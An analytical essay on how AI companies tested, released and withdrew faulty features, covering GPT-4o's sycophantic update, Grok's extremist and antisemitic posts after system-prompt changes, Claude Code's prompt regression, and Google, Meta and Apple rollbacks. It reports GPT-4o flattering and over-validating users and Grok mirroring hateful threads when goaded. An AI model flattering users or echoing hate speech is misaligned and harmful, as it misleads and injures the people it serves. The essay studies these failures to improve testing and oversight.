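OpenAI had a warning from its expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote afterwards that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to their sources, the team found that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in over-the-top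 language, and it created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts can be true if the formal test results never included the discussion. That would hardly excuse OpenAI, since its review would then have left out the most important finding.

The company launched HH anyway because users had liked it. The decision was understandable, since experts sometimes dislike a new version that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI would release very little if any tester could stop a launch on a hunch. But instead of weighing a hunch against a statistic, the managers could have tested the hunch in about a day. Someone could have collected 100 bad business plans and asked HH about each one twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's request for money. An honest model would rate each plan about the same both times. If the old version had praised 10 of the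 users' own plans and HH had praised 40, the difference would have been too large to put down to chance or taste.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, also discouraged sycophancy. Drawing on his experience as a former OpenAI employee, Steven Adler says in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company definitely should have had such tests. The launch was therefore premature, because OpenAI could have foreseen the fault and tested for it while users kept using the chatbot they already had.

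OpenAI's priorities also contributed. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success inside the company. Longer testing helps little if managers treat higher use as proof that an update works.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's own timetable shows how quickly the update reached everyone and how long it took to undo.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
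|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Started the rollout |
| Friday 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Started a full return to the previous version |
| About Tuesday 29 | Finished, some 24 hours later |

Users reacted quickly, complaining loudly within two days. One had mockingly asked ChatGPT about a soggy cereal café, and it replied that the idea "has potential".

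The previous version, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't return to an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

A company can miss this kind of gradual decline if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a test flags a model that agrees with users' false statements 5 percentage points more often than its predecessor. Five updates that each add 3 points will all pass, leaving the model 15 points worse than it started. A fixed limit, such as agreeing with no more than 10% of false statements, would stop the decline at the first version that exceeded it.

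### How a system prompt changes a model's answers

OpenAI caused GPT-4o's flattery by retraining the model. xAI's failures in 2025 came from the instructions that Grok received with each conversation, not from training.

The system prompt is part of the text from which a language model predicts each next word, so changing it changes the answers without any change to the model itself. The effect is hard to predict because the model doesn't apply an instruction as a fixed rule. An instruction to be frank can also make rude or bigoted text more likely, since the three often occur together in the training data. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), a report by NPR, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and only predict the next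 word.

The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, one question asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok replied that it could not answer without neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, which allowed "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. Grok still leaned left on topics such as abortion and discrimination, so the prompt strongly influenced its answers but did not completely control them.

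### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok chatbot that answers posts on X. Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised but did not name the person responsible, according to Neowin.

The person who made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to add further checks, publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a post, since deleted, that an employee had altered the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

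On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok significantly and that users should notice a difference. Over the weekend, the company added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. According to xAI, a separate code change at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July also brought back some old instructions. They were live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on Tuesday. That day, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about a user's surname.

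xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three passages it blamed. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

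The instruction about tone was probably the most dangerous on X, where Grok's replies appear in public threads. If a thread already contained extremist posts, matching its tone meant writing another one, which gave Grok's next reply even more extremist text to match. xAI confirmed that the old lines made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Michigan Public reports that neo-Nazi accounts took advantage of this and goaded Grok further.

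### Old code or intended instructions

xAI insists that the whole affair was an accident. Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider that it was "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that an unintended update had activated obsolete instructions in the software connecting Grok to X.

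The timing supports this explanation. The weekend instruction about politically incorrect claims had been in place for at least a day before the night-time code change, but the worst posts appeared on the Tuesday after that change. It is also hard to see what xAI would have gained by having Grok praise Hitler in the week of a new model launch.

But xAI clearly wanted Grok to be more provocative. In June, Musk had accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" after an answer about right-wing violence, and had promised to change it. By the morning of 8 July, Fortune (2025) was reporting that users saw a shift to the right after xAI told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. xAI removed the weekend instruction that day, so it must at least have suspected that the new wording was part of the problem. Yet The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's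 "horrific behavior"* points out that even the revised prompt encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them. On 15 July, according to the New York Times analysis, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that also allowed such claims.

xAI's published prompts can't settle the matter. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending politically correct people appears nowhere in the published history. This fits xAI's story, since obsolete instructions might well sit in a different piece of code. But it also means that outsiders can't check when xAI wrote the line or who reactivated it, although the company had promised in May to let the public see its prompts.

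Another objection comes from the programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison (2026) in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt can't make other companies' models behave like Nazis, and that xAI must have been much laxer about safety. Musk came close to agreeing. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Lim wrote in her letter that the model was unaffected. She may be right that nobody had changed it that week, but both statements would make sense if the model had never been very resistant to hateful prompts.

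xAI most likely loosened Grok's instructions deliberately and then accidentally loosened them much further. One could test this by running the same model on the same threads with only the weekend instruction, with only the old lines, and with both. xAI's ablations must have been similar, but it has published no figures from them.

The night-time change was a premature launch in any case. xAI had seen in May what a changed prompt could do, and it could have replayed a few hundred hostile threads in an hour before putting the new code on X. Lim wrote that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok, so either this change bypassed them or they missed the fault. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked whether testing before the May and July updates had shown any signs of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI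 released the updates. Testing would have helped less with the weekend instruction, because xAI returned to that policy even after the scandal.

### Reviewing and testing every change to the prompt

After the May incident, xAI needed a review that one employee could not bypass. A written policy isn't enough if an engineer can still edit the live prompt alone. The software that deploys prompts should block a new one until a second person has approved that exact text. It should also log who wrote the change, who approved it and when it went live, so that whoever is on duty can find the cause of a sudden fault within minutes.

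A review of the prompt file alone would have missed the July change, because the old lines came from other code. A company therefore has to check the fully assembled text that reaches the model. It can automatically compare the standing instructions in each conversation with the approved version and raise an alarm if they differ. Such an alarm would have gone off at xAI shortly after 11 pm on 7 July. Willison recommends automating publication too, so that GitHub updates whenever xAI puts a new prompt into use, and calls the manual process "clearly not adequate".

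A colleague's approval is not enough, because a harmful instruction may look harmless. In April 2026, to make its programming tool Claude Code less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what followed. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing before its release on 16 April. While investigating complaints about the tool's quality that two earlier changes had already caused, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

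A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model's success rate falls from 60% to 57%, a company has to test each version on about 4,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to measure the effect of each line by removing it.

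Fixes need the same tests as other changes. In mid-July 2025 xAI found that when a user asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) traces the fix on GitHub, where xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and later had to add "even when asked". If xAI had rerun a saved set of questions about Grok's identity after each edit, it would have seen whether the first wording worked.

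### Releasing in stages

A staged rollout gives an update to a small share of users first and expands to more users only after a check. The idea was familiar in AI well before ChatGPT. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps from February to November, starting with the smallest version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce disinformation. Those stages differed in the size of the model, not the number of users, and OpenAI could not reverse any of them because anyone could download and keep a copy.

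In 2026 leading companies often stage major releases by type of customer. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The first phase covered only selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The next phase, for Business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, began a day later, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic had similarly given its Mythos model to selected companies first.

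Choosing customers this way makes sense if the main fear is that criminals will misuse the model. It is less likely to reveal embarrassing answers, because a bank's security team doesn't ask a chatbot about relationships or business ideas. To find those answers, a company needs a random sample of ordinary users and enough time to learn from them. One day is too short to find faults that build up over repeated conversations. For changes that might make Claude Code less capable, Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts with "soak periods", in which it waits and watches before extending a change to more users.

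Releasing a change to a small share of users first should limit the harm if the change is faulty. If a chatbot has ten million conversations a day and one in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a full release produces 20,000 bad outputs in two days, compared with 200 for a release to 1% of users.

But this assumes that the company finds and repairs the fault in two days, whatever the size of the rollout. If it waits for complaints, it will take far longer to notice the fault in a small rollout. Say that one bad output in 100 leads to a complaint, the company acts after 50 complaints, and the repair takes a day. The company then won't act until there have been 5,000 bad outputs, however many users have the update.

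| How the company detects the fault | Share of users | Time to detection | Bad outputs before detection | Bad outputs during the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 complaints | All | 12 hours | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 50 complaints | 1% | 50 days | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |
| Daily check of a random sample | All | 1 day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Daily check of a random sample | 1% | 1 day | 100 | 100 | 200 |

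If the company relies on complaints alone to find the fault, the small rollout prevents 9,900 bad outputs, all of them during the repair. Before the repair, it only delays the discovery. The result may be worse in practice, since few companies would wait 50 days. After a week at 1%, they would have seven complaints, take the low number as a good sign and release the update to everyone.

A daily random sample finds a fault after a certain time, whereas complaints reveal it only after a certain number of people have been harmed. By the 3/n rule, if one conversation in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the update has 100,000 conversations a day or ten million. Since sampling takes the same time to find the fault at either scale, the smaller rollout prevents 99% of the harm. At full release, complaints arrive before the first daily check, so a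 company should use both sampling and complaints.

GPT-4o shows the limits of staged releases. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a small first stage, and HH passed it because the company measured approval and return visits. Flattered users rarely complain. If one user in a million posted critical screenshots, there would be 500 such critics among 500 million weekly users, but only about five in a 1% trial, and each of them might have thought the odd answer was a fluke. A longer trial would have helped only if OpenAI had also checked the answers for flattery.

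### Live monitoring and a rehearsed rollback

After releasing a product, a company mainly finds the problems it has decided to look for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The first warnings were emails that Altman and other executives received in March from people describing astonishing conversations, in which they said ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages, but the company released HH the following month without testing it for sycophancy.

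xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May, yet it says it noticed Grok's bad replies only on the morning of 8 July, hours after the change. Perhaps the worst ones had not started until then. But the old instructions remained active until about three in the afternoon, so at least three hours passed between the discovery and the moment xAI stopped the replies.

In the example above, each hour at full release adds about 417 bad outputs. OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new faults. A two-hour rollback would prevent about 9,200 of those bad outputs at full release, but only 92 at a 1% release. A fast rollback therefore helps most with changes that go to everyone at once, as edits to a system prompt easily can.

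How quickly a company can return to the previous version of a product depends mostly on preparation. It can keep that version ready to run, practise and time the switch before each launch, and name someone who may order it at night without calling a meeting. It also needs to know that the previous version is acceptable. OpenAI could not have known this about GG, its previous version, without a test for flattery.

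Engineers also have to know which change to undo. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code between early March and mid-April 2026, each affecting different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline in quality. One introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Staff took more than a week to find it, partly because two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use the exact version the public gets. Spacing out changes would also help, since complaints that start the day after a release are easier to trace if nothing else changed that week.

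## After a failure: withdraw, roll back or patch

When a product starts failing in public, the company has to respond before it knows much about the fault. It has screenshots, some perhaps faked, and usually doesn't know how often the fault occurs. It can withdraw the feature, restore an older version, restrict what the feature does, or leave it running while patching it.

### Choosing a response

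The right choice depends on how much harm a bad output does compared with the good a normal one does, and on whether the company can isolate the requests that cause trouble. In an invented example, a feature gives a million answers a day, of which 1,000 are bad. Medical questions make up 5% of its use but account for 800 of the bad answers.

| Harm of one bad answer, measured in good answers | Best response |
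|---|---|
| Less than about 62 | Leave the feature up and patch it |
| About 62 to 4,750 | Block medical questions |
| More than about 4,750 | Withdraw the feature |

Blocking medical questions prevents 800 bad answers but loses 49,200 good ones, or about 62 for each bad answer prevented. Withdrawing the rest of the feature prevents the last 200 bad answers but loses another 949,800 good ones, or about 4,750 for each. If the company can't tell which requests cause the trouble, it can't block only those, and it should withdraw the whole feature once a bad answer does about 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good.

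The decision is easier when there is an acceptable older version, because users then lose only what the update added. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update without taking ChatGPT offline. A company that has just added a feature to an established product can likewise roll back by removing the feature. Tay was a new product, so Microsoft had no earlier version to restore.

Withdrawing a feature is easiest in the first few days, before people rely on it, but that is also when the company knows least about the fault. It can switch the feature back on if the fault turns out to be trivial, but it can't recall a false picture that thousands of people have copied. Patching suits mild, scattered faults, though engineers tend to fix the examples in the news and miss similar ones that nobody has posted yet.

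### Google Earth's "create image" button

Google Earth shows satellite and aerial pictures of almost the whole planet, and journalists use it to check where and when something happened. On 30 July 2026 Google gave Google Earth's web users worldwide a button for altering those pictures. The button captured the user's view of the map, and Google's image model Nano Banana 2 redrew it to fit a typed description. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), a Google product manager invited people to "type whatever you want to see" and suggested showing pupils a "hyper-realistic" Pompeii or adding a cabin to a lakeside plot.

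As precautions, Google let users save a picture only inside their own Google Earth project and put both a visible and an invisible watermark on every picture, according to its *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, reports only digital watermarks, which people can't see. The discrepancy hardly matters, since anyone could get round the export limit with a screenshot and crop out a visible mark.

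Henk van Ess, an expert in online investigation, asked Google's AI satellite image editor for images of an Iranian nuclear plant, a bombed hospital in Gaza, a crash in Amsterdam and a group of refugees on the US-Mexico border. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). NPR's staff made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. A reporter for Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) typed a few words to add craters to an image of an American air base, for free.

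Google at first defended the tool, saying that anyone unsure about a picture could have Gemini or Google's Lens look for the invisible watermark, and that it prevented images on harmful topics. Joseph Cox of the technology site 404 Media, quoted in Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026), objected that misinformation doesn't work like that. He was right, because people who share a shocking picture seldom check it first. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that in her group's research on text, even a plain disclaimer often failed to stop people from following bad advice. A watermark that viewers have to look for will probably be less effective than a disclaimer.

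Google removed the button on 31 July. Android Authority (2026) reported the launch at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 30 July, and Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, reported the removal at 4:26 p.m. the next day. The tool was therefore available for up to 32 hours, possibly a little longer than the "less than a day" given in some reports.

Withdrawal was the right response. The button was a day old, so nobody depended on it, and Google Earth worked well without it. The fault was also hard to isolate, because a filter that blocks "nuclear plant" also blocks an honest planning proposal, and a forger can ask for concrete domes and cooling towers instead. Google might have limited the tool to drawings that nobody could mistake for photographs, which would have kept much of its value for architects and teachers. But it had advertised the tool's realism, so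 the failure was partly one of design.

Removing the button did not stop the fakes, because people can still get Google Earth imagery and alter it with Google's AI separately. Early in the US war with Iran, Iranian media showed false pictures of damage to an American base in Bahrain, apparently made from Google Earth imagery with Google's AI, according to NPR. Van Ess feared that an official can now dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI because everybody knows the tool existed. One widely followed account on X called the damage to satellite imagery "immediate, catastrophic". Nobody has measured that damage, and the earlier fakes had already given officials an excuse to dismiss genuine photographs. A week after the removal, Google had not answered Hong's question about whether the feature would return.

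### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

Meta had withdrawn an image feature three weeks earlier, although that one worked as intended. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, an image model, in its chatbot Meta AI. A user could type the name of any adult's public Instagram account, and the model would make a new picture from that person's photographs.

Meta's AI image tool could use photos from any public Instagram account unless its owner opted out. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) reports that owners had to find "Sharing and Reuse" in Instagram's settings and switch off separate options for posts and reels. Meta was still rolling out these options, so some owners may not have found them. Opting out didn't delete pictures that others had already made. Meta didn't notify owners when someone used their photos, so most had no reason to look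 for the setting.

People who set an account to public have agreed to let strangers see their photographs, which is different from letting strangers make new images of them. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, a reporter for the technology site CNET put a colleague's face on a pirate in under a minute, and the colleague did not know until someone told her.

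Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. But critics objected to any picture made without consent, however harmless. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that the talent agency CAA asked for clear, documented consent. The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, told its members on 9 July to opt out and called anything short of a conspicuous opt-in unacceptable. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was being thoughtful about what to do next.

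A few hours after Axios published that remark, Meta removed the option. Timestamps in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) put the launch at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on 7 July and the notice of removal at 3:45 p.m. on 10 July, 76 hours and 40 minutes later. The rest of Muse Image stayed available, including its effects for Instagram Stories, so the Identity Theft Resource Center overstates the removal when it writes that Meta pulled Muse Image from Instagram entirely.

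This fault was easy to isolate because it lay in a single option. Meta could instead have kept the option and reversed the default, as CAA and the union wanted. It didn't explain why it chose removal. The feature would probably have been of little use at first, when few account owners had agreed to it, and removing it was probably quicker than building a way to ask everyone. Meta didn't mention the pictures people made during the three days in its notice.

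### Why Google left AI Overviews up

Google responded very differently in May 2024, when its search engine began giving absurd advice. The company had just started showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries by a language model placed above the ordinary results. The model draws on pages that Google's ranking software finds. According to Google's blog post of 30 May, *AI Overviews*, the model therefore rarely makes things up, but it can misinterpret a page or draw on an unreliable one.

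The two most famous answers came from unreliable pages. Hardly any serious website discusses how many rocks a person should eat, so the summary repeated a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue came from a discussion forum. Google said it had tested the feature extensively, with red teaming, samples of typical searches and a trial on part of its live traffic, and had found it about as accurate as the short extracts it already showed above search results. Typical searches are a poor test for this fault, because they usually return plenty of good pages.

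Google also had to work out which screenshots were real. It said many were fake, including alarming ones about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. A company can check screenshots against its own records, but outsiders can only repeat the search, which may give a different answer.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes and listed several of them:

- It improved the detection of nonsensical questions, which should not get a summary.
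- It limited the use of satire and humour as sources.
- It limited the use of forum posts and other users' material where they could lead to misleading advice.
- It stopped showing summaries for kinds of searches where they had not been helpful.
- It tightened the rules for health questions, on top of an existing aim to avoid summaries of breaking news.

Several of these changes restrict the feature as much as they repair it. *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results*, in Tom's Guide, reports that BrightEdge, a firm that tracks search results, found AI Overviews on 11% of searches, down from 27% at launch. If that estimate is right, Google had quietly withdrawn the feature from more than half the searches that used to show it.

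The company defended leaving the rest up by saying it had found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million unique queries that showed a summary. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so a summary can be wrong without violating them. Counting unique queries also hides repetition, because 100,000 people asking how many rocks to eat would count as one query.

Oumi, an AI company, later tested the accuracy of the summaries for The New York Times on 4,326 searches, using a standard set of factual questions. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google said the study had "serious holes", and a fixed set of questions isn't a sample of what people search for. Still, an error rate of 9% is 630,000 times as high as one in seven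 million, and both figures can be accurate only because they count different things.

Google wrote in 2024 that it doesn't fix queries one by one. In January 2026, after The Guardian found misleading summaries about liver tests, Google removed them only for specific search phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded searches could still produce a summary.

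Patching was a defensible response to the advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, which few people would have followed. The usual argument for patching, that people depend on the product, is weak here because they depended on Google Search, which had worked for 25 years without AI summaries. They would have lost very little if Google had paused the summaries for a week while it made its dozen changes. For health questions a pause would have been clearly better, because a wrong range for a liver test doesn't look absurd to the patient reading it.

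### Apple's news summaries

Apple responded much more slowly than Google or Meta. Its phones could use a language model to combine several alerts from one app into a single line. On 13 December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary under its name read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had not shot himself. The BBC said the same summary was accurate about news from Syria and South Korea, which made the false item more believable.

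Apple declined to comment and didn't respond to the complaint until Monday 6 January. By then its software had also announced the winner of a darts championship before the match began and falsely reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The company promised an update that would make clearer when its AI had written a summary. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders replied that this "just transfers the responsibility to users", according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. The objection is sound, because readers who see the label know that AI wrote the summary but still have to open the article to find out whether it is true, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

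On 16 January 2025, 34 days after the complaint, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics, and added a warning about errors to the settings, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). Apple could limit the withdrawal this way because its software already sorted apps into categories. The same model had reportedly garbled emails and private messages too, but those mistakes did not embarrass news organisations.

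The delay may have been partly technical. The programmer Willison (2024) understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. Apple made the change through a software update, first in test versions of iOS 18.3, so ordinary users didn't get it until they installed the finished version. But that can't explain why the company took 24 days to answer the BBC.

The summaries came back in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. Users could now choose them for each category of app, and every news summary carried a label, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reports that the news option had a warning in red that a summary "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Apple said it had improved the summaries, though the warning suggests it still expected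 mistakes. Reporters Without Borders had demanded zero risk of a false headline, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. No language model can meet that standard, so the demand amounts to a permanent ban. It would have been more practical to let each publisher decide whether Apple could rewrite its headlines, since the publisher's name is on them.

### What determines how fast companies act

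The time since launch is a poor measure of how quickly a company reacts, because a fault may go unnoticed for weeks. The table also lists the time since the first known public complaints, which is often approximate.

| Case | Time from launch or update | Time from public complaints | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 16 hours | Under 16 hours | Stopped one Twitter account |
| Grok's extremist posts | 16 hours | Under 16 hours | Stopped text replies on X |
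| DPD's chatbot | About a day | Under a day | Switched off the AI part |
| Google Earth | Up to 32 hours | About a day | Removed a button |
| GPT-4o | About 3 days | 1 to 2 days | Edited the system prompt, then restored the old model |
| Gemini's pictures of people | About 3 weeks | 2 days | Blocked one kind of request |
| Galactica | 3 days | Under 3 days | Closed a web demo |
| Instagram accounts in Muse Image | 77 hours | 2 to 3 days | Removed an option |
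| AI Overviews | About 2 weeks | About a week | Made more than a dozen changes to search |
| Grok's image editing | Unclear | About 2 weeks | Restricted who could edit, then which edits |
| Apple's news summaries | At least 8 weeks | 34 days | Updated the software on phones |
| Bing Chat | About 10 days | About 12 weeks | Capped conversation length |
| Lee Luda | About 3 weeks | Unclear | Suspended the service |

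Bing's 12 weeks run from the complaint on Microsoft's forum during the trial in India.

Companies did not act faster when the harm was worse. xAI took about two weeks to restrict sexualised pictures of real people, probably the worst harm in the table, whereas DPD dealt with a chatbot that swore in about a day. Apple let its software keep making false claims about named people for five weeks after the BBC complained. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people within two days, over images that injured nobody, such as one of a Black pope.

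Press attention explains more. Google acted on Gemini's false pictures only after they had spread on X, and Microsoft overlooked the complaint from India but capped Bing's conversations within days of the press coverage. But attention alone isn't enough to get a quick response. Few complainants can attract more attention than the BBC, and Apple still didn't answer it for over three weeks.

A company can quickly withdraw a feature that is easy to switch off, but only if it wants to. In all eight cases where the company acted within about three days of the complaints, it could make the change on its own servers or accounts. But Google could also have switched off AI Overviews centrally, and xAI could have done the same with image editing. Google most likely treated AI Overviews differently from the button in Google Earth because AI Overviews mattered far more to its business. Thirteen cases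 are too few to prove this, and the fake satellite images were also more dangerous than the pizza advice, which may help explain the difference.

### What an hour of outside testing would have shown

An hour of testing would have been more than enough to find the problem in Google Earth. Van Ess described four requests, and all four produced fakes. If Google's filters had refused even half of such requests, the chance of all four getting through would have been only about 6% (0.5⁴). The fakes that other journalists published are weaker evidence, because journalists are unlikely to publish refusals. The Washington Post's Evan Hill publicly wondered whether Google had red-teamed the idea at all, and Google didn't mention red-teaming in either of its statements on X.

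Testing would probably have revealed Apple's fault too. A tester with a file of old news alerts could compare 200 summaries with the original headlines in an hour. If one in 100 was false, the tester would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. Apple has not published the real rate. Even without such a test, Apple had a warning on 21 November, about three weeks before the British launch, when a journalist posted a summary of New York Times alerts that read "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported only a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

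With AI Overviews, the result would have depended on the tester. If one in 1,000 answers was absurd, someone typing 100 ordinary searches would have had about a 10% chance of seeing one. Someone who knew how many jokes internet forums contain, and who picked questions that only forums and satirists answer, would probably have found one within an hour. Google says practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, but how to keep cheese on a pizza is a normal question.

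No test of Muse Image's output would have revealed its fault, because the pirate picture was a success by Meta's standards. Meta's staff had chosen the default, so they already knew about it. They would have learned more by explaining it to ten Instagram users and asking whether they minded.

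## The public apology: what companies say and whether it works

After withdrawing or patching a product, a company usually publishes a statement. The company wants to restore its reputation, while the public wants to know what went wrong and whether it could happen again. These aims can conflict, because the details that best explain the failure are often the ones that embarrass the company most.

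### Six statements compared

Five companies published the six statements in the table. A repair means something the company had already done to the product. A promise counts as checkable if people outside the company could find out whether the company kept it.

| | Microsoft on Tay, 2016 | Google on Gemini, 2024 | OpenAI on GPT-4o, 2025 | xAI on Grok, 2025 | Meta on Muse Image, 2026 | Google on Google Earth, 2026 |
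|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says sorry | Yes | Yes | No, but admits a wrong decision | Yes | No | No |
| Names the fault | Broadly | Broadly | In detail | Broadly | No | Only as policy violations |
| Gives a cause | Partly | Yes, two | Yes, several | Yes, with the faulty instructions | No | No |
| Blames someone else | Yes, but also accepts responsibility | No | No | Partly, users' posts | No | Yes, users |
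| States a repair | Took Tay offline | Paused pictures of people | Restored the previous version | Removed old code | Removed the option | Removed the button |
| Makes a checkable promise | No | No | Yes, to announce updates and their known limits | Yes, to publish the system prompt | No | No |
| Warns of more failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Only three of the six statements contain an apology. Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for Tay's offensive and hurtful tweets. Raghavan, writing for Google, called some of Gemini's pictures offensive but said only that the company was "sorry the feature didn't work well". xAI used the strongest words, apologising for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" (quoted by Engadget), a phrase that leaves out who behaved horribly and towards whom.

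In its long post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that launching the update despite its testers' doubts was "the wrong call", though it never said sorry. That admission is worth more than a polite apology because it identifies a decision that people at the company could have made differently.

Google, OpenAI and Meta all used the phrase "missed the mark". Google used it about Gemini's image feature, and Meta later used it about Muse Image. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* quotes Sam Altman as writing, "We missed the mark with last week's GPT-4o update". The phrase implies that the company had the right aim but fell short of it. That is roughly true of Google and OpenAI, which had not wanted Gemini to produce images of Black Nazis or ChatGPT to flatter its users. But Muse Image did what Meta had designed it to do. Meta also wrote only that it had "heard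 the feedback" that the feature missed the mark, without quite saying that it agreed.

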